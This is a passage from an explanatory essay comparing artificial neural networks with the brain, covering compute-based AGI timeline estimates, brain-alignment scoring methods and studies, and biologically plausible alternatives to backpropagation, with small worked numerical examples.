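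The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that evolution and engineers use resources so differently that knowing how much one needs barely helps predict how much the other will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody should have expected AGI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. The amount of computing AGI requires also depends on which algorithms people know, so there is no fixed amount for hardware to reach.

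Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the estimates are better for setting bounds than for picking a year. If a crude method would work with a certain amount of computing, better ideas can only bring AGI sooner. This is a good answer to the complaint that engineers may find a method that needs less computing, and it fits Carlsmith's view of his figure as a budget. But the argument holds only if the crude method would work. Having enough computing to run a mind doesn't guarantee that any known training method would produce one, and Cotra had to guess how much training that would take.

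Kokotajlo's comparison of engines with bird muscle is one case where a biological benchmark worked, though only in hindsight.

Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker against estimates for emulation. An emulation has to use the brain's own method, so the computing it needs depends directly on the number of synapses and how much detail each one needs. Better programming can reduce the amount of computing, as event-driven simulation does, but the builders can't leave out anything the brain depends on.

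## Whether artificial networks represent the world as the cortex does

Engineers don't have to use the brain's method, but their networks may have ended up with something like it. If a network that learned only to name objects represents a dog much as a monkey's visual cortex does, engineers may be recovering parts of the cortex's algorithm without studying the cortex. Neuroscientists test this by comparing the activity inside networks with recordings from brains. This compares the representations, not how either system learned them.

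### Measuring representational alignment

To measure representational alignment, researchers show the same images or sentences to a network and a brain. They record the brain's responses and save the output of every unit in one layer of the network. Nobody knows in advance which units should correspond to which neuron, so the researchers fit a linear map, which predicts a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the units' outputs:

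predicted response = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

They choose the weights using most of the images and test the predictions on the rest.

Brain-Score is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by such tests. According to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), the Brain-Score software reduces the network's units to 25 combinations that vary closely with the recordings. It then fits the map on 90 per cent of the images, tests it on the other 10 per cent, and repeats this ten times with different images held out. The score for a brain region is the correlation between predicted and actual responses for the median neuron.

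Suppose the map predicts that a neuron will fire 2, 4, 6 and 8 times in response to four held-out images, and it actually fires 3, 3, 8 and 6 times. Both sets of numbers average 5. The differences from the average are −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the predictions and −2, −2, 3 and 1 for the neuron, so the correlation is

(6 + 2 + 3 + 3) ÷ √(20 × 18) ≈ 0.74

A model cannot score a perfect 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the subject sees the same image. Researchers estimate the best score that this noise allows, called the noise ceiling, from repeated recordings or from how well other subjects' recordings predict this subject's. If the ceiling is 0.82, a score of 0.74 is normalised to 0.74 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.90. Some studies square both numbers to get the share of explainable variance, which here is about 0.81. The same result can therefore appear as 0.74, 0.81 or 0.90, depending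 on which measure a paper reports.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids fitting a map. It measures how differently a system responds to each pair of images, then checks whether the same pairs are far apart in the network and in the brain. Here is an invented example with three images, where a higher number means a bigger difference:

| Pair | Network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.3 |
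| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cat and car | 0.8 | 0.8 |

From smallest to largest, the network's differences rank 1, 3, 2 and the brain's rank 1, 2, 3. The correlation between the ranks is

1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (3 × 8) = 0.5

The dog and the cat are the closest pair in both systems, but the systems differ on which animal is further from the car. A real study with 100 images would compare 4,950 pairs.

RSA has no adjustable weights that could make a poor model appear to match the brain. But it normally counts every unit equally, so units unrelated to the brain region can hide a real match. The choice of method can also change how models rank. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) applied RSA to five versions of one small network, each with a different learning rule. Their ranking in higher visual areas differed between human brain scans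 and electrode recordings from macaques.

### The studies of 2014 and 2021

Daniel Yamins and colleagues published the founding result in 2014. They showed macaques 5,760 images of 64 objects against unrelated backgrounds and recorded from 168 sites in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects, and 128 sites in V4, an earlier stage. Among the many convolutional networks they tried, those better at recognising objects also tended to predict IT responses better. Their best network explained about 49 per cent of the explainable variance in IT responses, roughly twice as much as earlier models, although they had never trained it on brain recordings.

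*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) recounts that the order of processing also matched, with the network's last layer best predicting activity in IT and the layer before it best predicting activity in V4. A network trained to recognise objects even matched the neurons' activity better than one trained directly to predict it. This suggested that anything that learns to recognise objects well will develop features like the cortex's, and that neuroscientists could learn how vision works from advances in engineering.

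Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, extended the method to language. They compared 43 language models with recordings from people's language network, a set of regions mostly on the left side of the brain that respond strongly to language and little to music or arithmetic. The recordings came from three datasets. In one, people read passages, and in another, they listened to stories of about five minutes, both during functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. In the third, people read single sentences while electrodes recorded from the brain's surface.

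The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 scored close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on the passages and sentences, but only 32 per cent on the stories. Models that predicted the next word better tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44, and no other language task the team tested showed this relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

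The ceilings were low, so a score of 100 per cent does not mean that the model predicted the recordings well. For the passages, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, and 0.32² is about 0.10, so a perfect score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. For the stories, GPT-2's raw correlation was about 0.32 × 0.20 ≈ 0.06. Dividing by the ceiling is a reasonable correction for noise, but it overstates the model's performance if the researchers underestimated the ceiling.

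Their conclusion about prediction is also open to doubt. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* offers a rival explanation, in which learning to predict words gives a model many features that are useful for language in general, and the brain also uses these features for purposes other than prediction. One of Schrimpf's own findings fits this account. GPT-2's middle layers matched the brain better than its output layer, where the model's guess about the next word should be clearest.

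### Vision networks after the early gains

The hope that better engineering would keep producing better models of the visual cortex has not held up. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks of different designs and sizes on different amounts of data. They compared each one with recordings from four visual regions, including V4 and IT. They also tested whether the networks confused the same objects that primates confuse. If C is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the scores roughly follow

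match to the brain = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

These formulas give the following scores:

| Operations used in training | Match to the brain | Match to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10²³ | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The match to the brain levels off just below 0.48, while the match to behaviour keeps rising slowly. By these formulas, a behavioural score of 0.9 would take around 10³² operations, far more than any training run so far, though Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested. Adding data helped more than enlarging the networks. Training without labels led to the same plateau, as did every design they tried, although convolutional networks started ahead, matching the brain fairly well even before training.

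Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that as networks classify images more accurately, their match to the inferotemporal cortex (IT) first improves and then worsens. On Brain-Score, the match improved until networks correctly classified about 70 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. The best networks at that point explained about half of the variance in IT, and more accurate ones explained less. The team then tested hundreds of published networks on recordings from monkeys viewing different parts of natural scenes. About 30 per cent of the networks were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) had already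 found the same trade-off in 135 networks.

The choice of networks may explain why one study found a plateau and the other a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks under controlled conditions, while Linsley and colleagues compared finished networks, some of which had learned from huge collections of internet images. But Linsley's team found that neither the type of training data nor any design feature explained the differences among the more accurate networks. Both groups agree that greater accuracy no longer brings a better match to the visual cortex.

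Linsley and colleagues think the networks have found ways to recognise objects that primates don't use. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match came from a moderately accurate network, and more accurate networks relied increasingly on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. When the team trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the networks matched IT better. The basic design can therefore support a closer match, but training for accuracy alone doesn't produce one.

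This weakens the idea that engineers are rediscovering the cortex's methods as their systems improve. It also shows that these systems can keep improving at this task without becoming more like the brain, as the history of aeroplanes would suggest.

### Language models and the language network

Language models also stop becoming more brain-like early in training. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tracked eight Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, as they trained on 300 billion tokens. Their match to the human language network peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell. At the peak, they had trained on 15 to 60 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard.

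The models' match to the human language network improved while they were learning grammar, which they had mostly done after about 4 billion tokens. Their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving for much longer, but the match did not. AlKhamissi and colleagues think this is because the human language network mainly handles the structure of language. People with damage confined to that network can still do mathematics and reason. So the later abilities a language model learns are ones that, in people, depend on other parts of the brain.

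On this view a model could outgrow the language network and still resemble the brain as a whole. *The LLM Language Network* (2025) looked for a similar division of labour inside language models. It identified units that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words, as the human language network does. Disabling 1 per cent of a model's units, selected this way, disrupted its word prediction. The same method identified units that resemble the brain's multiple demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task. Disabling these hurt mathematical reasoning in some models but not in others, so language models don't consistently separate language from reasoning as people do.

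AlKhamissi and colleagues also found simpler explanations for some earlier results. In 2021, larger models had seemed more brain-like, but they also give the linear map more units to use. When the researchers used 128 units from every model, size no longer reliably predicted the match. If sentences from one passage appear in both the training set and the test set, the map can also score higher because they share a topic. Holding out whole topics halved the raw scores. Even so, untrained models scored about half as well as trained ones, mainly because a transformer mixes information from earlier words into later ones before it has learned anything. The match is real, but the models still fall well short of the ceiling. The Pythia models are also small by current standards, so the study can't show how far the largest models have moved from the language network.

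Research on specific kinds of meaning has had mixed results. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes an fMRI study of sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which use the same words to describe different events. The results suggest that language models organise such meanings quite differently from people. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Mesgarani, 2026) reports on electrode recordings from people listening to a podcast. Simple features of speech, such as its sounds and grammar, explained most of the match between speech models and the brain. But the models also captured some of the brain's response to meaning that simpler features couldn't explain, and larger models captured more of it. Scale may therefore still improve the match on meaning, even if it no longer improves the overall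 match.

### The convergence thesis

Any resemblance between networks and brains may arise because the world allows only a few good ways to represent it. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT called this the "Platonic representation hypothesis", after Plato's idea that people perceive only the shadow of a deeper reality. They argued that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared model of the world. A network that must do many tasks has fewer possible solutions, and a larger network is more likely to find one that works for all of them.

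They measured how alike two networks are by listing, for each item, the ten most similar items according to each network and counting how many appear on both lists. Among 78 vision networks, the ones that could do more tasks were more alike. The researchers then compared vision networks that were given images with language models that were given the images' captions. Although the language models had learned only from text, the better ones were more similar to the vision networks.

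The highest agreement between vision and language was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists. With 1,024 pairs of images and captions, two unrelated networks would agree on about

10 ÷ 1,023 ≈ 0.01

of their neighbours. The agreement is therefore far above chance and also far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is mostly noise or a real difference.

Later tests support a weaker version of the thesis. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell converted one text model's representations into another's without using any matched examples, which would be very hard if the two had no common structure. But in 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that common measures of similarity tend to rise with network size, even when the representations have no real relationship. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared,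 but different networks still represented the same items as close neighbours.

If the cortex had also reached this shared model, better networks should match it more closely. In vision they did so only up to a point. Networks may be converging on something that the cortex only partly shares, perhaps because their builders use similar data and designs. A 2025 study by Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner looked for patterns of activity that recur across many vision networks and compared them with human brain scans. The patterns that most networks shared also best matched the brain, and fewer than ten of them per network were enough to preserve nearly all of that network's similarity to the brain. A network may therefore share a small set of patterns with the brain and other networks, and have many others that are unique to it.

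### What a high score can hide

Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and colleagues argue that high prediction scores are poor evidence of similar mechanisms. In photographs, an object's shape usually goes with a particular texture, so a network that uses only texture can score well at predicting the activity of neurons that respond to shape. They want researchers to run controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do with people.

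One such experiment, by Robert Geirhos and colleagues in 2019, used pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people chose either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96 per cent of the time. A standard network chose it 22 per cent of the time. This difference has since shrunk. In 2023 Google reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87 per cent of the time. That fits Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that behaviour becomes more human-like with scale, but it doesn't show that the networks' internal activity does too.

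The linear map can also succeed for trivial reasons. Brain scans taken close together in time tend to be similar whatever the person is reading, so if researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, a map can use this similarity to predict the test scans. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the datasets that Schrimpf had used for language and found that, with random assignment, a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. Holding out whole passages, as AlKhamissi and colleagues do, largely prevents this problem.

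In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made "model metamers" by adjusting noise until a chosen layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural image or sound. The network then gave both the same label, but people usually couldn't recognise the metamers made from later layers, and many looked like noise. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, which suggests that each network is insensitive to different changes in its input. Networks with better brain scores didn't reliably produce metamers that people found easier to recognise, so the usual scores don't capture this difference between networks and people.

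*System identification of neural systems* (2023) found that scores are also a poor way to identify the right model. Networks with very different designs scored nearly the same on recordings from monkeys, with a standard deviation below 0.03. If a convolutional network and a transformer predict IT equally well, we can't tell from their scores which works more like IT.

A newer test reverses the prediction and uses neurons to predict the network's units. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) reports on a study from York University in Canada that ran this test with 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 images in other styles. The networks generally predicted the neurons well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' features poorly. Chen and Bonner's result suggests this is because a network needs only its shared core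 to predict a brain, and the usual test does not measure the rest.

Defenders of these models reply that no two brains are identical either. Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* (Middlebrooks, 2025) that a poor model has to be distinguished from normal variation between individuals. Suppose a network predicts a monkey's neurons with a correlation of 0.55. If the ceiling based on repeated recordings from that monkey is 0.90, the network reaches 61 per cent of it. But if another monkey's brain predicts the same neurons with a correlation of only 0.60, the network does 92 per cent as well as that brain.

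*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) develops this into a method. It looks for the most restrictive kind of map that still works between two animals of the same species, then uses that kind of map between the network and the animals, in both directions. This answers much of the criticism of flexible maps, because the map to a network can be no more flexible than a map between animals. It also gives the York result a proper standard of comparison. Any recording covers only a small sample of neurons, so poor predictions of a network's units are evidence against the network only if the same neurons predict another animal's brain much better.

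Supporters can also point to experiments that change the brain's activity. According to *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), researchers have used networks to design images that make chosen neurons fire more than any natural image does. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation across photographs, because a network that relied on accidental features of the photographs would probably fail this test. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict neurons equally well. Researchers then used each model to create images that would control neural firing precisely, and some models proved better than others when monkeys viewed the images. Bowers asks for this kind of experiment, and the models partly pass it.

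### Predicting the brain and explaining it

Some teams now train networks directly on brain recordings. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2*, from March 2026, presents a model that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, three existing Meta models process the video, sound and text, and a transformer combines their outputs. A final layer, adjusted for each person, predicts activity at 70,000 points in the brain. Meta trained the model on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, and its accuracy was still rising as the team added data.

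TRIBE v2 often predicted a group's average response better than one person's scan did. On one high-quality dataset, its correlation with the average was twice that of the median person. Such predictions are useful for planning experiments, but a single scan is a weak baseline because it contains so much noise. If the noise has three times the variance of the shared signal, for example, a scan's correlation with that signal is only 1 ÷ √(1 + 3) = 0.5. The predictions are also coarse. If the 70,000 points cover the cortex's 16 billion neurons, each point averages over about 230,000 of them.

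The digital twin planned at Stanford will combine two kinds of scan. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of data collection, each for a different area of mental function. In the first round, people watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team records their brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner, which shows where it occurs, and then with magnetic sensors, which show how it changes from moment to moment.

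Neuroscientists disagree about what models that predict brain activity can teach them. In November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they debated whether these models will also help to explain how the brain works, and whether explaining it requires a model of the body. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars because they expect the models to keep improving with more data, as language models did.

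One reason for doubt is that the models are themselves hard to understand. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* compares the models with Newton's laws, which are short enough that someone can use them to explain to a child why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms. A model with a huge number of parameters may have no such summary. The Transmitter's *Trading places* adds that even a prediction that holds under many conditions doesn't reveal causes, which researchers have to find by measuring and changing the parts of the system.

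An artificial network is much easier to experiment on than a brain. Researchers can record every unit, disable any of them and repeat the test as often as they like. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, wants neuroscientists to treat language models much as biologists treat laboratory animals. One method she describes, "brain-tuning", trains an existing model further on brain recordings to make it resemble the brain more closely. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, the IBM researcher Takuya Ito sees the models as a faster way to produce hypotheses, which scientists then have to test in the laboratory.

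A model that predicts neural activity well can lead to an explanation of it, as one modest success has already shown. Linsley and colleagues describe networks that learned directly from recordings to predict the output of a salamander's retina. By examining the trained units, researchers worked out mechanisms for some of the retina's puzzling responses to moving objects, such as the way it anticipates motion. But they could match parts of the network to parts of the eye because scientists already knew a great deal about the retina's cell types and how they connect. Scientists have no comparable guide for most of the cortex.

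The role of the body is harder to test with the data these projects collect. An animal's movements change what it sees and feels next, so its brain and its surroundings continually affect each other. People in an MRI scanner have to lie still, so a model trained on their scans learns how the brain responds to a film but little about how it controls a body. Such a model could be very useful for research on perception, but describing the neocortex's algorithm would also require knowing how the cortex chooses actions and learns from the results.

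## Whether artificial networks learn and compute as the cortex does

Activity scores don't show how a network or a brain learned what it knows, or how the cortex combines that knowledge from one moment to the next.

Any learning system with many connections has to solve the credit assignment problem, which means deciding which connections to change, and how, so that the whole network performs better. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation. The cortex almost certainly can't run backpropagation in its textbook form, but it might do something with much the same effect.

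### Backpropagation in a small network

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. The input is 1. The weights from the input to the hidden units are 0.5 and 1, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are 2 and −1. If each unit simply passes on its total, the forward pass gives

hidden units: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 1 × 1 = 1

output: (2 × 0.5) + (−1 × 1) = 0

Suppose the right answer is 1, so the output error is 1. Each output weight changes by the step size times the error times the activity of its hidden unit. With a step size of 0.1, the changes are 0.05 and 0.1.

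The hidden units have no right answers of their own. Backpropagation works out their errors by sending the output error back through the output weights:

hidden errors: 2 × 1 = 2 and −1 × 1 = −1

changes to input weights: 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.1 × −1 × 1 = −0.1

After these changes the input weights are 0.7 and 0.9, the output weights are 2.05 and −0.9, and the output has risen from 0 to 0.625. A deeper network repeats the backward step for every layer.

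The brain could instead send one signal, such as a pulse of dopamine, to every synapse after a success. But in this example one hidden unit should become more active and the other less active, and a shared signal doesn't indicate which is which. A network that learns only from such a signal has to try many random changes, which becomes very slow as the number of weights grows.

### Why the cortex can't follow the same steps

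In 1989, the biologist Francis Crick raised several objections to backpropagation as a theory of the brain. The most famous is about the weights used in the backward pass. To find the hidden errors, the program used the same weights, 2 and −1, that it had used in the forward pass. A synapse carries signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections for the errors, and each would have to match the strength of a synapse on a different cell. The cortex has many feedback connections, but no known mechanism copies strengths from one set to the other.

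Timing is another difficulty, because backpropagation finishes the forward pass and stores every unit's activity before it sends errors back. An animal's senses would keep delivering new input while its brain did this. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, a modelling paper from April 2026, lists the separate phases and the stored activity among the problems a biological version has to solve.

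Errors can also be negative, like the second hidden unit's error of −1, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. And in an artificial network the errors don't change the units' activity, whereas the signals that drive learning in a real neuron also change how it fires.

### Feedback alignment

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward weights don't have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. If these weights are 1 and 0.5 in the small network, the hidden errors become 1 and 0.5 instead of 2 and −1. The second input weight now moves the wrong way, but the output still rises, from 0 to 0.285.

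Learning then improves because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. The second output weight has already risen from −1 to −0.9. As training continues, it tends to become positive, like the random feedback weight, and the errors reaching the hidden unit then have the right sign.

Feedback alignment works on small problems but does poorly on large ones. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tried it on the ImageNet photographs, and it misclassified more than 90 per cent of them. Backpropagation misclassified roughly 70 per cent in a network of the same design. That design had no shared filters because the cortex has none.

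Mohamed Akrout and colleagues came much closer to backpropagation on ImageNet in 2019 by letting the feedback weights learn. In one version, a forward weight W and its feedback partner B receive the same change at every step, and both decay slightly. The shared change cancels out of the difference between them:

W − B ← (1 − λ)(W − B)

With a decay rate λ of 0.01, less than 1 per cent of the original difference remains after 500 steps, so the need for matching weights no longer looks like a decisive objection. The biological evidence is limited, though, because nobody has shown that forward and feedback synapses in the cortex change together in this way.

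### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is the idea that neurons constantly predict one another's activity and that error signals carry the difference between the predicted and actual activity. A network that learns this way changes its activity before it changes its weights. In the best-known model, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, higher visual regions predict the activity of lower ones. Networks that classify images usually predict in the other direction, from the image to the label.

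In the small network, let x be the input, h₁ and h₂ the activities of the hidden units, w₁ and w₂ the input weights, and v₁ and v₂ the output weights. During learning, the output y is held at the right answer. The errors are

hidden error: eᵢ = hᵢ − wᵢx

output error: e = y − (v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

The hidden units then adjust their activity, at a rate r, to reduce the total squared error:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + r(vᵢe − eᵢ)

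The first term pulls each unit towards whatever would correct the output, and the second pulls it back towards what the input predicts. Once the activity has settled, the weights change:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ηeᵢx

vᵢ ← vᵢ + ηehᵢ

With the earlier numbers, both hidden units settle at 0.83 and the output error shrinks from 1 to 0.17. The hidden errors are 0.33 and −0.17, which have the same 2 to −1 ratio as the errors in backpropagation, but each weight change uses only information available at the two ends of the connection being changed.

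This removes the need to store a forward pass, but the weights must still match, since vᵢ appears in both the prediction and the correction. The brain would also need a way to represent negative errors, perhaps with separate neurons for "more than expected" and "less than expected".

Some neurons behave like this. Georg Keller and colleagues put mice in a virtual corridor whose walls moved as they ran, and found cells in the visual cortex that responded strongly when the walls suddenly stopped. Other results fit predictive coding less well. In 2024 Jacob Westerberg and colleagues reported recordings from mice and monkeys that had learned a sequence of images. When an image broke the sequence, neurons in the early visual cortex fired few extra spikes, although the theory implies a clear error signal there.

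Predictive coding has improved quickly as an engineering method. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reported a model with 15 hidden layers that performed close to models trained with backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection. Earlier models had done this only when some of their layers were trained with backpropagation. A doctoral thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), has a chapter on training networks with more than 100 layers.

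The largest test so far comes from the chip company Rain AI. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network on the full ImageNet collection. The correct label was missing from the network's top five labels for 13.23 per cent of test images, compared with 12.2 per cent when the same network was trained by backpropagation. They believe theirs is the first predictive coding network trained at this scale.

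Equilibrium propagation trains a network by letting it settle, nudging its output slightly towards the right answer and letting it settle again. The weights change according to the difference between the two settled states. This is still local, but a brain that used it would have to remember the first state while it settled into the second. The result is an advance for local learning, though the best networks of 2015 already had error rates below 5 per cent on the same test.

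Researchers have also started to ask whether locally trained networks match brain recordings better. One example is *Local learning is all you need* (2026), a paper on "brain-aligned predictive coding networks". A better match wouldn't confirm that the cortex uses the same learning rule.

### Prospective configuration

For years researchers mostly valued predictive coding as an approximation to backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that its differences from backpropagation are an advantage. Under the principle they call "prospective configuration", the network first finds the pattern of activity that learning should produce, then changes its weights to make that pattern permanent.

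In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it can't hear the water because its ear is injured, but it can still smell the salmon as usual. The bear should change its expectation about the sound but not the smell.

Suppose one hidden unit predicts both the sound and the smell, and every weight and activity starts at 1. With a step size of 0.1, one update by backpropagation lowers the expected sound to 0.81 and the expected smell to 0.90, because both depend on the hidden unit, which has become less active. Under prospective configuration, the hidden unit's activity first settles at 0.67. This is too little to predict the smell, so the weight to the smell grows while the others shrink. The expected sound falls to 0.92 and the expected smell only to 0.99. The unwanted drop in the smell is about half as large as the wanted drop in the sound with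 backpropagation, and about a sixth as large with prospective configuration.

Less interference between memories would help any animal that has to learn from single events. Song and colleagues also report that the principle reproduces patterns of activity and behaviour from several learning experiments on people and rats. This is suggestive, but they were fitting existing results, and other learning rules might also fit them. The method is slow on ordinary computers, which have to simulate the settling one step at a time.

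### Errors in dendrites

A pyramidal neuron may be able to keep its errors apart from its ordinary signals because of its shape. Inputs from lower regions tend to arrive on the short branches near the cell body, and much of the feedback from higher regions arrives on the long branch near the surface of the cortex. In 2018 João Sacramento and colleagues proposed that nearby inhibitory cells learn to cancel the feedback that the neuron expects. Whatever remains in the long branch is then the error:

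dendritic error = feedback from above − prediction by inhibitory cells

It can be positive or negative because it is a voltage, and the neuron can use it to adjust the synapses near its cell body without a separate learning phase. A network based on the model misclassified about 2 per cent of the MNIST handwritten digits, a modest result on an easy test.

The 2026 paper on cortical error neuron microcircuits presents a model in which dedicated neurons carry errors. The model learns continuously, without stored activity or separate phases. An adjustable "nudging strength" sets how much errors affect ordinary activity. When it is low, the model learns much as backpropagation does, and when it is high, errors push neurons towards target activities, as in prospective configuration. The paper describes measurements that could distinguish this circuit from competing models.

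Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT has produced some of the most direct evidence for individual error signals. In a 2023 preprint, the team described mice that controlled a display with their brain activity. Some neurons moved the display towards a reward and others moved it away. Signals in the neurons' dendrites differed between the two groups, as expected if each cell received an error with its own sign. This is good evidence that the brain doesn't learn only from a shared reward signal. It doesn't show how the brain computed the individual signals, or whether it could do so through many stages of processing.

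Learning also requires assigning credit to earlier activity. When a language model mispredicts a word, backpropagation can adjust how the model processes a word thousands of places earlier, because the computer has stored the whole calculation. Synapses can hold a chemical trace of recent activity until a later signal arrives, but this trace contains much less information.

All leading language models were trained with backpropagation rather than any of these rules. Differences in hardware weaken this as evidence against the rules as theories of the cortex. Graphics processors suit backpropagation but are slow at letting a network settle, which a physical circuit could do very easily. The cortex probably sends something like individual errors to its neurons, but nobody knows yet how closely they resemble the ones backpropagation would compute.

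### Attention and recurrent loops

Signals in a transformer pass through each layer once for every word or word fragment. In the cortex, feedback connections form loops, so a neuron can receive the effects of its own output within a fraction of a second. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues found that when a picture was hard for feedforward networks, monkeys' visual cortex needed about 30 milliseconds longer to identify the object. The delay suggests that the cortex was using these loops to refine its first estimate.

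A feedforward network can imitate a loop for a limited number of steps. For example, three layers with the same weights can do the same calculation as a circuit that updates itself three times. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that a transformer can in principle reproduce any recurrent calculation this way until it runs out of layers. To continue the calculation beyond that, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which reduces a rich internal state to a few words, whereas the brain's loops can sustain a thought without putting it into words.

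A transformer has fewer loops than the cortex but keeps a much better record of the recent past. Attention can retrieve what the model computed at any earlier word in a conversation, as long as that word is still in the context window. People can hold only a few things in mind at once and forget most of them within seconds unless they rehearse them.

### Transformers and the hippocampus

The closest mathematical relative of attention in neuroscience is a model of memory. Suppose a brain stores an association between a cue k and a memory v by strengthening the synapses between cells that are active together. If q is a later cue, the rules for storing and recalling are

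M ← M + vkᵀ

recalled = Mq = Σ (k · q)v

where M is the table of synaptic strengths. The brain recalls a mixture of everything it has stored, in which each memory counts for more the better its original cue matches the new one. Attention calculates nearly the same sum with its queries, keys and values, except that it first converts the matches into proportions.

Whittington and colleagues (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, used this similarity to connect transformers to their earlier model of the hippocampus and the cortex next to it. That model learns a code for its position, updates the code whenever it moves, and stores what it senses together with its position. If it moves north, east, south and west by equal steps, the code returns to its starting value and the model recalls what it sensed at the starting point.

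To turn a transformer into something similar, they replaced its usual labels for word order with a position code that changes with each movement. The keys and queries came from the position code, and the values came from sensory input. After training to predict what it would sense next, the network had units that resembled cells in the brain's navigation system, including grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points, and place cells, which fire in particular locations.

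Whittington and colleagues base the relationship on the mathematics and don't treat the similar cells as proof that brains work like transformers. The mathematics relates a modified transformer to a *model* of the hippocampus, so its importance for biology depends on how good that model is. The relationship has already been useful, since it suggested a new explanation of how place cells arise.

The hippocampus is also not part of the neocortex. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that a transformer is best compared with this system because both bind separate items into structures and retrieve them from partial cues. It adds that the analogy is about function, not anatomy. Engineers also use attention for images and sound, for which the brain relies heavily on the sensory cortex. If the comparison is right, they are using one kind of memory operation for work that the brain divides among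 many regions. Hawkins would see a link to the neocortex, since he thinks every cortical column contains something like grid cells, but that is still a hypothesis.

### A global workspace in language models

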